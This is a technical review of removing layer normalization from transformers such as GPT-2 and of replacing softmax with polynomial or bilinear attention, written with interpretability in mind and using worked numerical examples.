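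Somani removed all 25 normalizations one after another during 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens. The last removal finished at step 3,400. The constants ranged from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.30 near the output, so a single constant for the whole model would not have worked. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

Removing normalization probably hurts performance more than this figure suggests. Somani compares the result with the model before the 5,000 extra steps, but a control with the same additional training would probably have improved. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model without normalization did better than the original model, which Somani says may be partly due to the longer training.

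Somani also checked that folding left the model unchanged. At first, the folded and unfolded versions seemed to differ considerably, because the low-precision arithmetic common in training can round two algebraically equal formulas differently. Somani then repeated the folding at high precision and compared the two versions at standard precision. The largest difference in any logit was 0.00007, the losses differed by 0.00004, and the two versions always agreed on the most likely next token.

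As an alternative to removing layer normalization, Somani tried designing a more convenient normalization and training with it from the start. The best of several designs was BandNorm, which subtracts the mean, adjusts the totals of the positive and negative entries separately, and recombines them. Like sparsemax, it is piecewise linear. A model trained with BandNorm reached a loss of 3.318, against 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data. The model with normalization removed had a loss 0.11 lower than the BandNorm model's, even though the former also used sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Somani now recommends removing layer normalization instead.

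### Newer model families

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most later language models use RMSNorm and gated MLPs. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia, a family of models released in 2023, but ran out of time to complete the experiments. In 2026, conference slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues still listed whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

The claims have also become more cautious. The 2025 version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version adds "Small" to the title, making it *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract describes LayerNorm as "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models".

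No published work appears to have removed normalization from a finished model with gated MLPs by fine-tuning. The closest evidence on a modern design comes from small models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained on children's stories, which use RMSNorm and SwiGLU, as Llama does. But they gradually removed normalization during the original training, when the weights were still changing a lot, and the largest model had only 30 million parameters.

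### What removal would give a bilinear transformer

With constant scales, the division in front of a bilinear layer B folds into its matrix D, and the MLP step becomes

x + B(x)

with the new D. This is a polynomial of degree 2, with no denominators to track through later layers and no leftover square roots. Biases inside the layer cause no trouble either, since they now multiply constants instead of input-dependent scales.

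Without layer normalization, the attention scores would also become exact polynomials of the residual stream, and researchers who freeze a model on one prompt would only need to store the attention patterns. Sharkey's expansion of a one-layer transformer omits normalization, so it would apply exactly to a working model whose attention patterns are known.

Softmax would remain, and it would be harder to approximate with a truncated power series. Without normalization to limit the attention scores, the series for the exponential is reliable only for scores of the size that ordinary text produces.

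No one appears to have tried removing layer normalization from a bilinear transformer by fine-tuning. It could be harder than on GPT-2, because a bilinear layer squares any error in scale. If a token's scale is 25 percent above the constant, the output of a bilinear layer without biases is 56 percent too large.

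## What normalization was doing, and whether bilinear models can train without it

GPT-2 predicts text almost as well after fine-tuning has removed its layer normalization. But Baroni and colleagues found that their altered models differ from the originals in how confident their predictions are, how they treat the first token of a text, and how they respond to unfamiliar characters. These differences limit how far researchers can study an altered model in place of the original.

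### Confidence neurons

GPT-2's last MLP layer contains a few neurons that researchers call confidence neurons. They have large output weights but favour no particular next token. Each one adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This increases the scale that the final normalization divides by, which shrinks all the logits. The ranking of tokens hardly changes, but the probabilities become more even.

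Suppose the stream has three entries and the unembedding reads only the first two, as the logits of two tokens. RMSNorm turns (6, 0, 0) into (1.73, 0, 0), which gives the first token a probability of 85 percent. If a confidence neuron adds 8 to the third entry, RMSNorm turns (6, 0, 8) into (1.04, 0, 1.39), and the probability falls to 74 percent. If the scale were constant, the third entry would not affect either logit.

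Baroni and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights are large but whose effect varies little across logits. They found the same neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the model without LayerNorm. They then replaced the activations of the top three with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by over 3 percent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 percent. The effect was smaller in the control and absent in the model without LayerNorm.

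The neurons kept the weights that identify them as confidence neurons, but lost their function. Someone using weight-based analysis on the altered model could therefore recognise them and wrongly conclude that they still work.

The altered models also tend to be overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, roughly the difference between an even choice among 17 tokens and one among 13. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.)

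Fine-tuning itself may account for part of this change, since these figures for Medium do not include the control. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues report an entropy of 2.396 for the original model, 2.358 for the control and 2.381 for the model without LayerNorm, so the control was the most confident. The calibration error was 0.022 for both the original and the control, and 0.025 for the model without LayerNorm.

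Disabled confidence neurons do not explain why removing LayerNorm raises the loss. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly all of the original gap on the filtered Pile.

### First tokens and attention sinks

The first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium grows to a length of 3,600 with LayerNorm, but stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer without it. The penalty on differences in scale encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty.

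Many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and many had linked sinks to the unusual length of the first token's vector. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent, so most sinks survived even though the huge vectors had disappeared.

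*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two are connected in the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors, and late blocks cancel them. In between, normalization makes these vectors nearly constant. For example, RMSNorm turns (3000, 1500, 1, −2) into about (1.79, 0.89, 0.0006, −0.001), and changing the last two entries to other ordinary values would barely affect the result. Heads can therefore learn to attend to a fixed vector.

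This is a convenient way to produce a sink, but not a necessary one. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the enormous values by changing the normalization, the sinks remained. They found that sinks depend mainly on the dimension of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. GPT-2 can also identify the first token from the learned vector it adds at each position.

Softmax itself may create the need for sinks. Its weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere. One influential view, described in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), is that attending to a sink lets the head do almost nothing. Another view is that sinks keep deep models from mixing the tokens' information too much. Neither explanation depends on normalization, which fits the small drop in GPT-2.

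### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests which parts of a model matter for a prediction. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in some detail, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes. This requires a separate run for every vector tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference in each vector between the two runs by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that vector.

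Attribution patching's estimate is often poor for the residual stream, and normalization was an obvious possible cause. Neel Nanda, who described the method in 2023, called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Suppose a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). RMSNorm's output changes from (1.41, 0) to (−1.41, 0). But the gradient along this direction is zero, because a slightly longer or shorter vector gives the same output, so attribution patching predicts that the patch has no effect.

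Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes estimates of patching effects more accurate, using 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block and compared the estimates with the true effects. The estimates were no more accurate than in the fine-tuned control, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). In a post about the work, they conclude that other nonlinear operations, such as softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limitation.

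A bilinear MLP would make one of these errors easy to calculate. For a bilinear layer B and a change δ,

B(x + δ) = B(x) + (terms linear in δ) + B(δ)

The gradient captures the linear terms exactly, so the estimate misses only B(δ). For the polynomial 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂², moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the value from 3 to 6, but the gradient estimate is 8. The missing −2 is the polynomial's value at the step δ = (0, 1). Across several layers the missing terms multiply, and softmax would still add its own error.

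### Unfamiliar text

The three passages that raised GPT-2 XL's average loss to 130 show how quickly errors can grow without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues list the loss on each token of one of them, a piece of program code indented with tabs. The loss is a little over 30 on most of the early tabs and reaches 399 at a line break some lines later. It stays between 66 and 812 for the next 27 tokens, then jumps to 62,000 and, on the following token, to 1.7 million.

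The errors therefore spread to tokens other than the unfamiliar ones, plausibly through attention. An oversized vector at one position supplies oversized values to every later position that attends to it, and no later normalization brings them back to a normal size. In the original model, normalization would give each layer a vector of the usual length, even if its direction made little sense.

### How far the altered model can stand in for the original

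Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can use their models as proxies for the original GPT-2 models, but recommend caution because the internals are similar but not identical. Their experiments indicate that the proxies are least reliable for studying how the original models control their confidence, represent first tokens, and respond to unusual input.

The last difference is a problem for weight-based analysis, whose main attraction is that its conclusions cover untested inputs. An exact statement about the altered model still covers those inputs, but it may not hold for the original model. Average loss on ordinary text doesn't measure how closely the two models agree on other inputs. A researcher who finds a mechanism in the altered weights therefore needs to check it in the original, for example by disabling the same components there. The alternative is to deploy the altered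 model, so that the model studied is the one in use.

### Why bilinear layers amplify errors of scale

Bilinear layers square any error in the scale of their input, unlike the ordinary MLPs in GPT-2. Doubling the input of a ReLU layer without biases only doubles its output.

A ReLU layer also has a Lipschitz constant, a fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, but a bilinear layer does not. For example, raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises x² by 0.21, but raising x from 100 to 100.1 raises it by 20.01. In 2026 Riggs cited this difference as a reason fine-tuning away normalization might not work for bilinear layers, or for the SwiGLU layers of current models, which also lack a Lipschitz constant.

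A stream with a single number and two MLP layers illustrates the effect of removing normalization. Suppose a typical token has size 1 before the first layer and 2 before the second, and removing normalization has fixed the two scales at these values. The first layer adds f(x) and the second adds 2f(x/2), where f is either ReLU or the square. A typical token then goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in both versions. The table gives the final value for other inputs. With normalization active, both versions add 1 and then 2, whatever the input.

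| Input | Normalization active | Constant scales, ReLU | Constant scales, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 13 | 40 | 6,160 |

An input that is 10 percent too large makes the ReLU version's output 10 percent too large and the bilinear version's 24 percent too large. The ReLU version multiplies a small change in any positive input by 4, while the bilinear version multiplies it by 9 when the input is 1 and by 2,331 when the input is 10. An input of 10 is plausible because the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium is nearly ten times as long as the others.

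Depth makes this much worse. If each layer adds the square of its input, a stream that starts at 10 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after six layers, compared with 125 layers if each layer only doubles the stream.

Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, develop a general theory of such growth. They bound the size of what a layer adds by c‖x‖^q + b, where ‖x‖ is the length of the layer's input. If q is 1, as it is for an ordinary MLP, the resulting bound on the stream grows exponentially with depth. If q is greater than 1, the bound grows double-exponentially, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially. A bilinear layer falls in this second case, with q = 2.

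Multiplying each layer's output by a small constant, a common way to stabilise deep networks, keeps a polynomial model polynomial but does not change q. For instance, if a stream starts at 10 and each layer adds 0.1 times the stream's square, the stream still grows to 20, 60, 420 and then 18,060.

The theory also suggests a more precise version of Riggs's argument, in which the particular concern with bilinear layers is that their output grows quadratically with their input. Softmax attention has no Lipschitz constant either, and Gu and colleagues show that its sensitivity can grow with the square of the length of its input vectors, faster than that of a gated MLP. Yet GPT-2 works without normalization before its attention layers. One difference is that attention's output grows only linearly, because its weights sum to 1 and a weighted average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it.

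These bounds describe the worst case, which a trained model may never approach. But there is evidence that real models use the amplification. Sun and colleagues traced the enormous values in Llama 2 7B to SwiGLU layers. For the tokens in question, the activation function hardly changes its input, so the layer acts almost exactly like a bilinear one. Each affected entry of its output is approximately

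λ(v·x)²

where λ is a single dominant eigenvalue of the interaction matrix and v is its eigenvector. The affected entries share nearly the same v, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. A normalized vector in this model has length 64, so (v·x)² can reach 4,096, while for a vector in a random direction it averages about 1.

Removing normalization from such a model would expose every layer in between to these values at full size. Fine-tuning would probably have to eliminate them first, as it did in GPT-2. This may be possible without much harm to performance, since Sun and colleagues report suppressing the values without making the models worse at predicting text.

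The best evidence against Riggs's concern is that Kanavalau and colleagues removed all normalization from small SwiGLU models during training, and the loss rose by at most 1.8 percent. Like a bilinear layer's output, SwiGLU's output grows quadratically along many directions, so quadratic growth does not rule out removing normalization from a model with eight layers. It is still unclear whether this would work in a model with 32 or 80 layers.

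### Training with no normalization at all

Small models can also be trained without normalization from the start, rather than having it removed later. *TinyModel*, which Noa Nabeshima released in 2024 for interpretability research, has four layers and 44 million parameters and was trained on children's stories without layer normalization. It isn't a polynomial, because it has ReLU activations. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization to work only for small language models.

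With bilinear layers in place of ReLU, such a model would be a polynomial once its attention patterns were fixed. The one-layer transformer of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg is an example. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier whose output is a degree-2 polynomial of its input. It has an embedding, one bilinear layer and an unembedding, with no biases or normalization, and it recognises digits in photographs of house numbers with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. But both models have only one bilinear layer, so they avoid the compounding growth that makes deeper models difficult to train.

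Training larger models without normalization can fail even with ordinary MLPs. Gu and colleagues tried to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch without it, but training diverged. So normalization in GPT-2 seems to matter more for learning the weights than for using them afterwards.

### One scale for the whole sequence

The two-layer bilinear attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has no MLPs and no normalization inside its layers. The single number by which it divides all positions before the unembedding is

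s = √((1/d) Σ_j h₀ⱼ² + ε)

Here h₀ is the first token's vector after the last layer, d = 256 is its dimension and ε is a small constant. The logits at position i are W_U h_i / s.

As with a final RMSNorm, the division affects only how confident the predictions are. Everything before it is a polynomial of degree at most 5 × 5 = 25. This division is easier to handle than RMSNorm because s depends only on the first token, since the first position can attend only to itself. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so one could calculate all possible values of s in advance. If every text began with the same marker, s would be a constant, and the logits would be exact polynomials.

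This scale provides some stability. If training makes the vectors at all positions longer by the same factor, s grows with them and the logits stay the same. But if the vector at position 7 becomes a hundred times too long while the vector at the first position stays normal, s does not correct this. It also doesn't stabilize the second layer, which takes the first layer's output as input before the division.

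The model trained successfully on about 3.9 billion tokens, but it has only 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also limited the size of each gradient step, a common precaution against instability. Their experiment shows that two layers of bilinear attention can train with almost no normalization, but it did not test bilinear MLPs or deeper models.

### Dynamic Tanh and its relatives

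Another approach is to limit each entry of the vector separately. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs and found that, in deeper layers, the points form an S-shaped curve. The points for any one token lie on a straight line, because normalization divides all its entries by the same number. Tokens with extreme entries are divided by larger numbers, so their lines are flatter, and the lines together form the S. About 99 percent of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

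They therefore replaced normalization with a function of this shape, which they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

tanh(z) is close to z for small z and levels off at −1 and 1. The number α is learned and shared by all entries, while γ and β play the same role as the gain and bias in LayerNorm. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens with DyT and with RMSNorm. The loss was 1.60 with DyT and 1.59 with RMSNorm at 7 billion parameters, 1.54 and 1.53 at 13 billion, and equal at 34 and 70 billion. To get these results, they had to choose the starting value of α carefully and add a learned scaling factor after the embedding.

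These results are encouraging for bilinear MLPs, because Llama's SwiGLU layers grow with their input in much the same way as bilinear layers do. DyT bounds every entry of a layer's input, so the layer's output is bounded too. However, a model with DyT is not a polynomial, because tanh levels off. The power series of tanh, z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, converges only when z is between about −1.57 and 1.57. At z = 2, the first two terms give −0.67, but tanh(2) is about 0.96.

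DyT removes the coupling between entries, since each output entry depends only on the matching input entry. But Baroni and colleagues object that it is still a nonlinear function whose role in the model nobody understands.

Zhu and colleagues also tried removing tanh and keeping only the learned scaling, which would suit a polynomial model. They tested this on two image classifiers with ordinary MLPs. Training diverged in both, after they had reached accuracies of 58.5 and 61.0 percent. With tanh, the same classifiers reached 80.3 and 82.5 percent. A trained GPT-2 can work with constant scales, but a single learned scale per layer was not enough to keep these classifiers from diverging during training.

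Stollenwerk (2026), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives DyT from RMSNorm. If y is the output of RMSNorm for a vector x with n entries, then

∂y_i/∂x_j = (√n/‖x‖)(δ_ij − y_i y_j/n)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Dropping the terms that connect different entries and treating ‖x‖ as a constant leaves a separate equation for each entry, whose solution is a scaled tanh.

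A more direct route starts from RMSNorm itself. Its denominator contains x_i² plus the squares of all the other entries. Replacing the sum of the others with a learned constant β gives

y_i = √n · x_i/√(β + x_i²)

which Stollenwerk calls DyISRU. In a simulation with outliers of increasing size, DyISRU reproduced RMSNorm's effect on them with an average error below 0.01, against 0.33 for DyT. Stollenwerk did not train any models with it.

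DyISRU looks more algebraic than tanh, but it is less convenient than RMSNorm for exact analysis. A bilinear layer after RMSNorm divides every product of two entries by the same s², which is a polynomial. After DyISRU, the product of the first two entries is

n · x₁x₂/√((β + x₁²)(β + x₂²))

Here the square roots do not cancel, and every pair of entries has a different denominator.

### Normalizing only the queries and keys

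Some models normalize inside the attention layer to keep the attention scores from becoming too large. Gu and colleagues found that normalizing only the input to the queries and keys, and not the values, MLPs or residual stream, was enough to keep their GPT-2 from diverging. In their theory, this makes attention's sensitivity grow linearly rather than quadratically with the input's length.

Normalizing only the queries and keys would be attractive in a model with softmax attention and bilinear MLPs. The attention pattern isn't a polynomial anyway, and this normalization doesn't make any other part of the model non-polynomial. If a researcher freezes the attention patterns from one prompt, the rest of the model is a polynomial with no normalization scales to store. But the GPT-2 in the experiment had ordinary MLPs. The output of a bilinear MLP grows quadratically with its input, and nothing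 would limit the size of the residual stream it reads, so that growth would need some other control.

With bilinear attention, it matters where the normalization goes. If it acts on the token vectors before the query and key matrices, the pattern becomes

(x_iᵀW₁x_j)(x_iᵀW₂x_j)/(s_i² s_j²)

The denominator contains only squared scales, so each entry of the pattern is a ratio of polynomials. The pattern is also bounded, so for a text of a given length the layer's output grows linearly with the size of the vectors rather than with their fifth power. If the normalization instead acts on the finished queries and keys, as in Riggs's models, square roots generally remain.

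*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* shows that bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention can train together at 500 million parameters, but its models still compute a separate normalization scale for every token.

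## Replacing softmax with polynomial attention

Softmax exponentiates the attention scores and divides them by their total, and a polynomial replacement can use neither step. The simplest replacement uses the raw scores as weights. Squared attention squares each score, and bilinear attention multiplies scores from two separately learned matrices.

### Linear attention and its denominator

Polynomial attention grew out of efforts to make transformers faster. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, introduced linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. They started from a general form of attention:

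output_i = Σ_j sim(q_i, k_j) v_j / Σ_j sim(q_i, k_j)

Here q_i, k_j and v_j are the query, key and value vectors, and sim measures how well a query matches a key. Softmax attention sets sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d), where d is the head size. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead use φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function applied to the query and the key separately.

"Transformers are RNNs" keeps the attention weights positive with a feature map φ that replaces each entry z with z + 1 if z is positive and with eᶻ otherwise, so φ is not a polynomial. A polynomial φ would remove the exponential, but the output would still be a ratio of two polynomials because attention divides by the sum of the weights.

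The same limit applies however the weights are computed, as long as they are non-negative and sum to 1. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (Roheda, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proves that a layer with such weights can match a polynomial on all inputs only if the polynomial has degree 0 or 1. The layer's output grows at most linearly with the token vectors, whereas a polynomial of higher degree eventually grows faster. A head that always attends equally to every token is one of the degree-1 cases, since its output is a plain average.

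Polynomial attention therefore has to drop the denominator. With raw scores as weights, a head computes

output_i = Σ_j (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j

Each term contains x_i once and x_j twice, so the degree is 3. Raw scores can't be safely normalized by dividing by their sum, because they can be negative and add up to zero, as 2, −1 and −1 do.

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study stacks of L such layers, which compute polynomials of degree 3^L. They also prove that the function a single layer computes almost always determines its QK and OV matrices, up to a scalar factor that can move between them.

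Without the denominator, the output can grow with the number of tokens, which makes training less stable. Dividing the output at position i by i would counteract this growth. The model would remain a polynomial because i does not depend on the tokens' values. Roheda and colleagues mention an earlier ReLU-based attention variant that uses a similar fixed factor.

Dropping the denominator also has advantages. Each weight depends only on the two tokens involved. A head can also give every token zero weight, which removes one suggested reason for attention sinks.

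### Squared and bilinear attention

Raw scores are not very selective. A token with a score of 10 gets only ten times the weight of a token with a score of 1. Squared attention squares each entry in the score table, which raises the ratio to 100. But a score of −10 also becomes 100, so a strong mismatch counts as much as a strong match.

Bilinear attention learns two QK matrices and uses the weight

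(x_iᵀ W₁ x_j)(x_iᵀ W₂ x_j)

Squared attention is the special case in which W₁ and W₂ are equal. Whether or not they are equal, the attention pattern has degree 4, and multiplying by the value raises the degree to 5. A bilinear MLP then doubles it, so one complete block without normalization has degree 10, and twelve blocks have degree 10¹².

The two tables let a head combine conditions. One table might score whether an earlier token is a noun and the other whether it is plural, so that a token needs both properties to get a large weight. But the weight is also large and positive if both scores are strongly negative, so training has to avoid or exploit such cases.

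Elementary algebra connects the two forms. If s and t are the scores from the two tables, then

st = ((s + t)/2)² − ((s − t)/2)²

A bilinear head is the difference between two squared heads, with QK matrices (W₁ + W₂)/2 and (W₁ − W₂)/2 and the same OV matrix. The squared heads may need twice the head size, because the sum of two matrices can have twice the rank of each. The minus sign allows negative weights, which a single squared head cannot produce.

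### An example with three tokens

This example uses an attention head of size 2 at the third position of a text, where its two queries are (2, −1) and (1, 1). The example replaces the value vectors with single numbers and omits the constant factor 1/√d.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the first table | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Key in the second table | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
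| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first query gives scores of 2, −1 and 3, and the second gives 1, 3 and 1. The next table compares four ways of turning these scores into weights. Only bilinear attention uses the second query's scores.

| Attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 1 | 2.46 |
| Linear, no denominator | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
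| Squared | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| Bilinear | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The softmax output lies between the smallest and largest values, 1 and 3, because it is a weighted average. The other three outputs lie outside that range. Bilinear attention gives token 2 a weight of −3, so it subtracts three times that token's value. Softmax could at most push the token's weight toward zero, and any subtraction would have to happen in the OV matrix, which is the same for every token.

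### Reordering the multiplication

Computing attention directly requires a table of n × n weights for a text of n tokens. Each score takes d multiplications, so the amount of computation grows as n²d. Bilinear attention allows a different order of operations that avoids building this table.

Let A and B hold the queries and keys of the first table, with one row per token, and let C and D hold those of the second. The pattern is (ABᵀ) ⊙ (CDᵀ). Its entry for positions i and j is a product of two sums, which multiplies out to

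(Σ_p A_ip B_jp)(Σ_r C_ir D_jr) = Σ_p Σ_r (A_ip C_ir)(B_jp D_jr)

On the right, the first bracket contains only numbers from position i, and the second contains only numbers from position j. Let A ⊛ C be the matrix whose row i lists all d² products of an entry of A's row i with an entry of C's row i. In other words, ⊛ takes the outer product of matching rows. Then

(ABᵀ) ⊙ (CDᵀ) = (A ⊛ C)(B ⊛ D)ᵀ

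In the example, the two queries combine into (2, 2, −1, −1). The keys combine into (1, 0, 0, 0) for token 1, (0, 0, 1, 2) for token 2 and (0, 1, 0, −1) for token 3. Their dot products with the combined query are 2, −3 and 3, which are the bilinear weights in the table.

If V holds the values, the output is (A ⊛ C)(B ⊛ D)ᵀV, and we get the same result whichever adjacent pair of matrices we multiply first. Starting from the right, we first compute (B ⊛ D)ᵀV by multiplying each token's combined key by its value and adding up the results. This gives 1 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 0, −1) = (1, 3, 2, 1). Its dot product with the combined query is 2 + 6 − 2 − 1 = 5, as before.

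The sum has d² rows and d columns when the values have d entries, so adding one token takes d³ multiplications, and n tokens take nd³. This is less than n²d when n is greater than d². For d = 128, the threshold is 16,384 tokens, which Riggs's post mistakenly gives as 1,600 at one point. For a million tokens, the reordered version needs about a sixtieth of the multiplications. These comparisons ignore constant factors.

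Katharopoulos and colleagues had already given the same threshold for attention with a squared kernel. Squared attention can do slightly better because many of the d² products repeat. For d = 2,

(q·k)² = q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂²

so three products per token are enough if the mixed one counts twice. Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, use this symmetry for every power of the score. Squaring needs d(d + 1)/2 distinct products, or 8,256 for d = 128. Bilinear attention generally needs all d², because its two queries differ.

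The reordering takes less compute with smaller heads. If a model keeps its total width but has twice as many heads of half the size, each head takes an eighth as much compute, so all of them together take a quarter as much. For d = 64, the threshold falls to 4,096 tokens.

### The causal mask

In a language model, each position may use only itself and earlier positions. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, write this restriction as an element-by-element product with a causal mask, a fixed table with ones for the allowed pairs of positions and zeros elsewhere. The mask only deletes terms from the polynomial, so it does not affect whether attention is polynomial.

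It does affect the reordering. Without a mask, one sum over all tokens serves every position, but with a mask, position 2 needs a sum over tokens 1 and 2 only. The solution is a running sum that gains one term per token:

S_i = S_{i−1} + (combined key of token i)(value of token i)ᵀ

The output at position i is the product of its combined query and S_i. In the example, S₂ is (1, 0, 2, 4), and adding token 3's contribution of (0, 3, 0, −3) gives S₃ = (1, 3, 2, 1). *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) states the principle that multiplying by the causal mask is the same as taking a cumulative sum.

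The amount of computation is still nd³, and the model can generate text without storing earlier keys and values. For d = 128, S has about 2.1 million entries per head, however long the text is. Storing two keys and a value for each token would instead take 384 numbers per token, which uses more memory than S once the text exceeds about 5,500 tokens.

Updating S one token at a time is slow in training, because graphics processors work best on many tokens at once. So *PolySketchFormer* (2023), which uses polynomial attention to speed up transformers, splits the text into blocks. It computes the table of weights directly and applies the mask within each block, and uses the running sum for everything before the block.

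### How many tokens a head can tell apart

The reordering also shows that the unmasked pattern has rank at most d², because it is the product of a matrix with d² columns and a matrix with d² rows. A table's rank is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be made as weighted sums. *Breaking the Low-Rank Dilemma of Linear Attention* (2024) proves that the rank of an element-by-element product is at most the product of the two ranks. Each score table here has rank at most d, so this rule gives the same bound of d².

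For example, if a head of size 1 uses raw scores, each weight is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. All positions therefore divide their attention among the tokens in the same proportions, and their weights differ only by an overall factor.

With bilinear attention, a head of size 2 can look up four items exactly. Suppose four tokens stand for a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Each token has two keys. The first is (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, and the second is (1, 0) for a circle and (0, 1) for a square. The two queries for the blue circle are then (0, 1) and (1, 0). The product of the two query-key scores is 1 for the blue circle and 0 for the other three items. The same construction works for d² items with head size d.

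Squared attention cannot match this, because a squared score is zero only where the score is zero. A head of size 2 can therefore exactly look up only two items this way. The matrix of squared scores can still have a higher rank than the matrix of raw scores. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) shows that squaring each entry of a rank-d matrix gives a matrix of rank at most d(d + 1)/2, and that some matrices reach this limit.

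The table below lists the number of products needed per token for each kind of weight. This number is also an upper bound on the rank of the unmasked pattern and, roughly, the text length at which the reordering starts to save computation.

| Weight | Degree of the output | Products per token | For d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (linear) | 3 | d | 128 |
| s² (squared) | 5 | d(d + 1)/2 | 8,256 |
| st (bilinear) | 5 | d² | 16,384 |
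| s³ (cubed) | 7 | d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 | 357,760 |

Softmax has no such limit. Even a head of size 2 can pick out one of any number of tokens by placing their keys around a circle. The matching key then has the highest score, and if the scores are large enough, softmax gives it nearly all the attention.

With a causal mask, the attention pattern has full rank whenever every position's weight on itself is nonzero, so the rank limit does not apply to the pattern as a whole. But later positions receive information about the first thousand tokens only through the running sum S, which has a fixed size. The part of the pattern that connects later positions to those tokens therefore still has rank at most d².

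### Quadratic and exponential weights

Polynomial weights are also less selective than softmax weights. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 1. Softmax gives the first token 89 percent of the total weight, squaring the scores gives it 9 percent, and using the raw scores gives it 1 percent.

Training can fix this for softmax by scaling up the QK matrix. Doubling all the scores raises the first token's share to more than 99.99 percent. With squared attention, doubling the scores makes every weight four times as large and leaves the share at 9 percent. The same holds for bilinear attention if both score tables double. A polynomial head can become more selective only by changing the scores relative to one another, for instance by moving irrelevant tokens' scores towards zero. If the thousand other tokens scored 0.1 instead of 1, the first token's share under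 squared attention would be 91 percent.

This difference may matter in practice. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) attributes much of softmax's effectiveness to its "sparse and spiky" weights, which are large for a few tokens and near zero for the rest. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) found that softmax attends more selectively than earlier forms of linear attention. Training a linear attention to imitate softmax recovered the spikiness and improved performance.

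Another remedy is to raise the scores to a higher power. In the example with a thousand competitors, cubing the scores gives the first token 50 percent of the attention, and the fourth power gives it 91 percent. But the number of products per token rises steeply with the power, and *PolySketchFormer* treats exact computation as impractical from the fourth power on. *Rethinking Attention* (2024), which tested polynomial weights on small image models, reports that models using powers above the third also trained poorly. Such powers are almost flat near zero, so small scores produce almost no gradient.

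A sum of several powers can also approximate the exponential. Heinsen and Kozachkov use the first four terms of its Taylor series and report errors about as small as the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic, but such a short series is inaccurate when scores are large. Their method and a similar one in *Expanding Attention* (2026) keep softmax's denominator, so neither is a polynomial.

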